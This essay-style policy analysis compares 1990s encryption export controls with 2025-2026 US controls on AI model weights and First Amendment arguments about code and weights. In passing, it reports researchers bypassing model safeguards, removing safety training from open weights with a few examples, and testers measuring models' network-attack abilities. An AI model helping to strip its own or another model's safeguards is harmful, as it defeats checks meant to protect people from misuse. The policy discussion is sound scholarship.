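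In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion and classify sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Scientific data is a difficult case for this view. A raw seismograph reading is as unreadable as a file of weights, yet a government that banned its publication would surely have a constitutional problem. Rozenshtein allows that the law may protect data, and that weights are in some sense a compressed version of the text a model learned from. He answers that people mostly use weights to run a model and seldom to describe anything. That is true of most downloads, but some researchers download weights to study them, and for them the weights are data in the ordinary sense. Kerr's padlock is still a fair reply, since studying an object doesn't turn it into speech. But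 the Ninth Circuit cared a great deal about how researchers used code, and a laboratory that published weights for other scientists to examine could offer similar evidence.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Paradis (2024) takes the data argument much further. He separates a model's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. For language models, he would give the weights the stronger protection, the reverse of Mark and Scher's view. He argues that people select the text a model learns from, and the Supreme Court said in 2024 that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read weights, because nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the raw file of a photograph either.

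Paradis is right that unreadability doesn't settle whether weights are speech. But a disc player plays back a song that somebody recorded, while a model produces new text that its makers never chose. Salib (2024), a law review article, makes this point about AI output generally, since systems like ChatGPT can produce almost any opinion, including ones that neither the developer nor the user holds. Paradis replies that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. That is true, and a law that banned either model for its politics should fail. But a law that restricted both because they could write attack code would be much closer to the ban on DVD-decryption code in *Corley*. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Salib and Rozenshtein wrote with Doni Bloomfield, defends limits on sharing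 weights on this ground.

Object code looks like a closer match for weights. Rozenshtein says that courts have wisely avoided repeating the *Bernstein* district court's view that it is speech, which is a little too strong, since *Corley* treated object code as speech between programmers. Still, the comparison doesn't add much to the case for treating weights as speech. A compiler produces object code from source code that a person wrote, so the district court could at least say that the object code still contained the original text. Developers write the training code and choose the data, but the training process sets the weights, so there is no original text for them to contain.

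Rozenshtein concedes the most on users' rights. He says the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even if the game's object code is not itself speech, because a ban would take the game away from players. A ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights in the same way. Salib also thinks the First Amendment applies, though less strictly, when a rule burdens speech by regulating the tools people use to speak.

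Rozenshtein answers that most people use hosted models and so don't need the weights. That was reasonable in 2024, but the restriction that the EFF opposed weakens it, because Anthropic complied by shutting both models down for everyone, including Americans. If the government can close hosted models too, it can hardly argue that they make the weights unnecessary. Gladstein's dissident would also object that a hosted model exposes her requests to the company. American courts might not hear her case if she lives abroad, but an American with the same worry could make the same argument. This seems to me the best speech argument for open weights, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that the weights themselves are a form of expression.

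### The gun-file ruling

The Third Circuit's opinion of February 2026 is the most important recent ruling on code as speech. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents code that could program a printer to make a gun. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is protected speech.

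The judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to assume that it does. Code with no expressive purpose or use is not covered. They rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive and running a program often isn't. They preferred to compare code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as products, like a compass. Anyone claiming protection must now give facts on five points, which the table applies to Snuffle, as the Ninth Circuit saw it, and to weights.

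| Question | Snuffle's source code | Weights of a large model |
|---|---|---|
| What is its technical form? | Text that programmers can read | Numbers that people can't read directly |
| How do people use it? | To state, test and review ideas, and to encrypt | Mostly to run or adapt the model, sometimes to study it |
| Who is communicating with whom? | A cryptographer with other cryptographers | A developer with anyone who downloads the file, or with their computers |
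| What is its purpose? | To explain a method and to carry it out | Mostly to produce output |
| What does it communicate? | How the cipher works | Scholars disagree |

Model weights have a weaker claim to be speech than Snuffle on every row of the table, but the claim is not hopeless. A university that released a model for other researchers to study would have a better case than a company that released one as a product.

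The Third Circuit dismissed the case because Defense Distributed had said too little about what its files were and how people used them, and had declined a chance to add more. The court did not decide that gun files are unprotected. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) therefore reads the decision as improving technology companies' chances of protection, if judges find their code expressive enough.

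Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to intervene. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on 10 August, argues that the Third Circuit has broken with the Sixth over when a program's function matters. The Sixth Circuit considers function only in deciding whether a restriction is justified, while the Third considers it first, in deciding whether the First Amendment applies at all. The petition is one side's brief, but the disagreement is real, and a federal court in Florida adopted the five-part test within about two weeks.

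The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey waived its right to respond, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court asked for a response. By early December the docket listed no decision on whether to take the case. The justices could also take it without reaching the question about code, since the petition first asks whether the case belongs in Texas or New Jersey. A win for Defense Distributed on code would give publishers of weights a better starting point, but a restriction on weights could still survive the kind of scrutiny that the DVD ban did.

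### Licensing weights without knowing whether they are speech

No American court appears to have ruled on whether publishing model weights is protected speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that the answer is unclear but argues that any system for licensing weights should still include First Amendment protections.

In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit objected both to the requirement that Bernstein get an export licence and to the way the licensing system worked. Officials had wide discretion, no firm deadline and little prospect of review by a court. Mark and Scher think that a licensing system for model releases could be upheld even if weights are speech, provided that it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and that the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. They think a law that classified AI research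 would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

These safeguards take time because courts are slow, and Mark and Scher worry that administrative procedure may not keep up with AI. But a developer who wins an appeal can still publish the weights, whereas published weights can't be recalled even if the government later wins. That is a good reason to let officials hold a dangerous release while a judge reviews it, but only for a short, fixed period.

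The federal government also faces limits outside the speech cases. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law first. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's AI framework as a de facto licensing system and notes that the government had still not published it as of October. If officials used unpublished rules to block a weight release, they would invite the same objection the Ninth Circuit raised in 1999.

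## Export controls on encryption and on AI models

### Forty bits

The licensing system that Bernstein challenged grew out of Cold War trade controls. According to Diffie and Landau, the United States had two sets of export rules. The Commerce Department licensed goods with both civilian and military uses, and considered whether foreign buyers could get the same thing elsewhere. The State Department licensed munitions, and its list included all encryption. A munitions licence covered a specific product for a named customer and could take months, so it was poorly suited to software sold through resellers. Foreign supply was not a factor under the munitions rules, so officials could block a sale even if the buyer would get an equivalent product from another country.

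In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security agreed on quicker approval for products with keys of at most 40 bits. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. Diffie and Landau say that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The other times in the table are calculated from that estimate, taken as thirty days.

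| Key length | Possible keys | One 1992 computer | A thousand of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 30 days | 43 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 5,400 years | 5.4 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 25 trillion trillion years | 25 billion trillion years |

A 40-bit key might keep out a colleague for a few weeks, but any government could break it within hours. Even so, the NSA can't have liked the deal much. Its interception equipment had to select which messages to record in a fraction of a second, and even weak encryption would have interfered with that if a few percent of the world's messages had used it.

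### Why the government gave way

In 1996 the government moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to Commerce. Some of the staff moved too, and few people expected much to change. That summer a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The administration ignored the advice for two years. In September 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products more freely, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

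A year later Vice President Gore announced a much larger relaxation of the controls, and the new rules came out on 14 January 2000. Key length largely stopped mattering, and a company could sell a mass-market product abroad after a single government review, normally within thirty days. People who posted open-source encryption only had to notify the government. Officials kept tighter control of specialised products for foreign governments and of equipment that protected national communications networks, which were the main targets of American eavesdropping.

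Lost sales were probably the main cause of this. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and foreign rivals were willing to sell what it could not. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2024) finds some evidence that American software firms lost market share. Their complaints reached Congress, where a bill to free encryption exports passed five committees in 1999. The administration announced its own changes before the full House could vote, which let it keep control of the rules. Gore was also running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support.

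European policy mattered most at the end. In 1998 the administration persuaded the thirty-three countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact, to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. Then reports about Echelon, an American-led eavesdropping network, convinced many Europeans that the United States was spying on their companies, and their governments lost interest in helping the United States limit encryption. In June 2000 the European Union freed encryption exports among its members and close partners, and the United States followed within weeks.

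The lawsuits probably affected the timing and form of the retreat more than the decision itself. By rewriting the rules, the government avoided the risk that the Supreme Court would use Bernstein's case to strike them down. Diffie and Landau give campaigners almost no credit for the change, but they credit open-source software. If an American operating system's source code was public, programmers abroad could easily add encryption to it, so leaving encryption out of the exported version achieved little. The military also had a reason to relax the rules, because it wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, and companies had little incentive to make such software if they couldn't sell it abroad.

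### Did the controls fail?

*Sovereign by necessity* says flatly that export controls on encryption failed, because knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software. Diffie and Landau say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. They argue that even in the 1990s it kept strong encryption from many people, both in the United States and abroad.

American companies could legally sell strong encryption to Americans, but those that did needed a second, weaker version for export, and the two had to work together. Foreign customers would also have known that they were getting the inferior version. Most domestic buyers weren't pressing hard enough for better security to justify the trouble, so companies often sold the weak version to everyone.

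Vermeer thinks export controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, although motivated users, who may have worried the NSA most, could still get it. The controls also did lasting damage. Engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and these were still causing security holes in 2015. The same practice contributed to flaws revealed in 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations.

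The encryption rules worked on ordinary customers, who used whatever came with their software. That suited an agency that wanted to read a great deal of ordinary traffic, so it is too simple to say the controls failed. But the rules missed a small number of determined people, and those are the people a government worried about AI-assisted attacks mainly wants to stop. The partial success of the encryption rules therefore helps supporters of AI controls less than they might hope.

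### The 2025 rule and the June directive

The United States first put model weights under export control in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a total that ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would take about four months to reach. The rule exempted published weights because officials judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that this created an odd incentive, since a foreign developer that trained a model on American-controlled chips could escape the licence requirement by giving the weights away.

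The rule never had much effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. *Sovereign by necessity* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers more cautiously to a policy of non-enforcement.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the next control by letter, without a published rule. On 12 June 2026 he wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's two most capable models. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, says Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of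 concern would get hold of the models. According to MLex (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the flaws found by this method as minor, already known and discoverable with other public models. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order on Mythos 5. By 1 July he had withdrawn the controls, and Anthropic was restoring Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for American organisations.

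The order lasted less than three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that it was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that one day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face's investigators later used. They call the release a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, though it could have hurried the release or changed its marketing overnight.

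The licensing order looks at least as much like a bargaining tool as a failed attempt to restrict exports. Foreign supply may have added to the pressure to lift it, but the government also got commitments in return. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

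Washington tried and failed to restrict PGP, which was already on computers around the world when investigators visited Zimmermann. Mythos was easier to restrict because Anthropic hosted it and could close customers' accounts. One letter was enough to cut off access to both models covered by the order the same day.

That is also why the order was legally new. Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had long held that using software on a company's servers was not an export, and had said so in three advisory opinions. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

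The June order resembles the encryption rules in that both were aimed at foreigners but also limited what Americans could get. Companies in the 1990s found it too expensive to maintain separate products for domestic and foreign customers, while Anthropic in 2026 couldn't separate the two groups of customers.

### The open-weights letter

In July, reports that the government might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models prompted two public letters. One came from the Little Tech Association, on behalf of 179 founders and companies. The better-known letter is dated 24 July and hosted by Microsoft. It cites the record of open-source software to argue that open weights will spread AI through the economy, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

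The history of open-source software is mostly about collaboration, which makes it a more convenient precedent for companies that want government support than the history of encryption, which is mostly about a fight with the NSA. The two histories overlap, though, because open-source software helped make the encryption rules unworkable.

The letter concedes that a developer loses control of weights on release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. It still opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. That is a reasonable case for good open models, but it doesn't address a release that turns out to be a mistake. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with tighter safeguards. A developer that had published the weights could have offered a safer version, but people who preferred the old one would have kept it. This is a strong argument for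 testing a model before its weights are released. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had endorsed binding tests before release, with government power to block unsafe models.

The companies that sell computing power, software and models are much more divided over open weights than the software industry was over encryption exports. The signatories of the letter in favour of open weights include Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the leading developers of closed models had not signed when the letter first appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the other side in Washington that week, over Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI has therefore been on both sides. Amazon signed a few weeks after its researchers' findings had led to the order against a hosted model. In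 the 1990s industry could tell Congress fairly simply that controls cost American companies sales, whereas a control on open weights today would cost some large American companies business and protect others from cheap competition.

### Copying, cost and chips

Vermeer compares AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. He finds two important similarities between AI and encryption. The finished product of each is information, which people can copy, and both have civilian and military uses. He advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. Just Security likewise expects export controls on open models to be porous, which seems right for weights that are already public.

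But making a leading model is much harder than copying one. Zimmermann wrote PGP alone. *Sovereign by necessity* cites estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that single training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. In Vermeer's comparison, nuclear technology had high barriers to entry and physical parts that a government could control, and encryption had neither. The most advanced AI models now look more like nuclear technology in both respects.

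However, the barrier to reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. About every eight months, better methods alone halve the computing needed to match an existing model. At that rate, matching a billion-dollar model would take about $16 million of computing four years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Controls on training can therefore delay a capability but can't keep it scarce for long.

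Chips are the most obvious point of control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent. The largest open models also need many chips to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of thirty-five 80-gigabyte chips. PGP, by contrast, ran on a home computer. But smaller open models do too, and anyone who can rent chips can run the large ones.

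Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The record on chips is mixed. The American government broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million of controlled chips in about eight months. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that three years of chip restrictions failed to hold China back and may have sped it up, since the gap narrowed in that time. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues more plausibly that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

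### Foreign supply, and how far behind it is

American controls on open weights would achieve little if foreign models were just as good, and estimates of the gap vary. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the leading Chinese models "at or near the frontier". Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, says independent measures place Kimi K3 within one generation of the American leaders. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

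British and American government testers gave a more detailed account of Kimi K3's hacking abilities that month, according to *Sovereign by necessity*. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. The testers also tested the models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome. The best closed models used about twenty of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

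These results don't fit well with "at or near the frontier", at least for hacking. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary attacker would have to get around. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For someone without access to an unrestricted closed model, the practical gap may be much smaller than the gap in scores.

A few months' lead still has some value, because defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. But it is a weak reason to permanently ban American open weights, since a foreign model would soon make the ban pointless for most purposes.

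The foreign supply of AI models is also more concentrated than that of encryption was in the 1990s, when any competent software company in Europe or Asia could write strong encryption. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that the fifty top-ranked AI models all come from the United States or China. Washington needed dozens of governments to cooperate on encryption, and Echelon helped drive them away. If Beijing also decided to restrict releases, the two governments could limit most future open models near the frontier, though not those already released.

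It is uncertain whether China will restrict open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July for encouraging open source, but in the same speech called for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### Protection and attack

Encryption and AI differ most in what their users can do to other people. Encryption mainly protects its users, and the government objected because those users included criminals and foreign states. A capable AI model can also help someone break into a stranger's network. Vermeer thinks the national security risks of spreading encryption were probably smaller than those now being discussed for AI.

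Built-in safeguards do little to reduce this risk once the weights are public. Gomes cites British government findings that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes. He argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because hosted models are vulnerable too. Researchers removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's hosted models through the company's customisation service for less than twenty cents. But OpenAI can monitor or close that service, while nobody can do so for a model on someone else's machine.

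Controls that turn out to be too strict are easier to correct. The encryption rules left people less secure, but officials could relax them. AI controls can also hurt defenders. The June order did so when government and business users in allied countries lost access overnight, but officials can restore access to a hosted model in a day.
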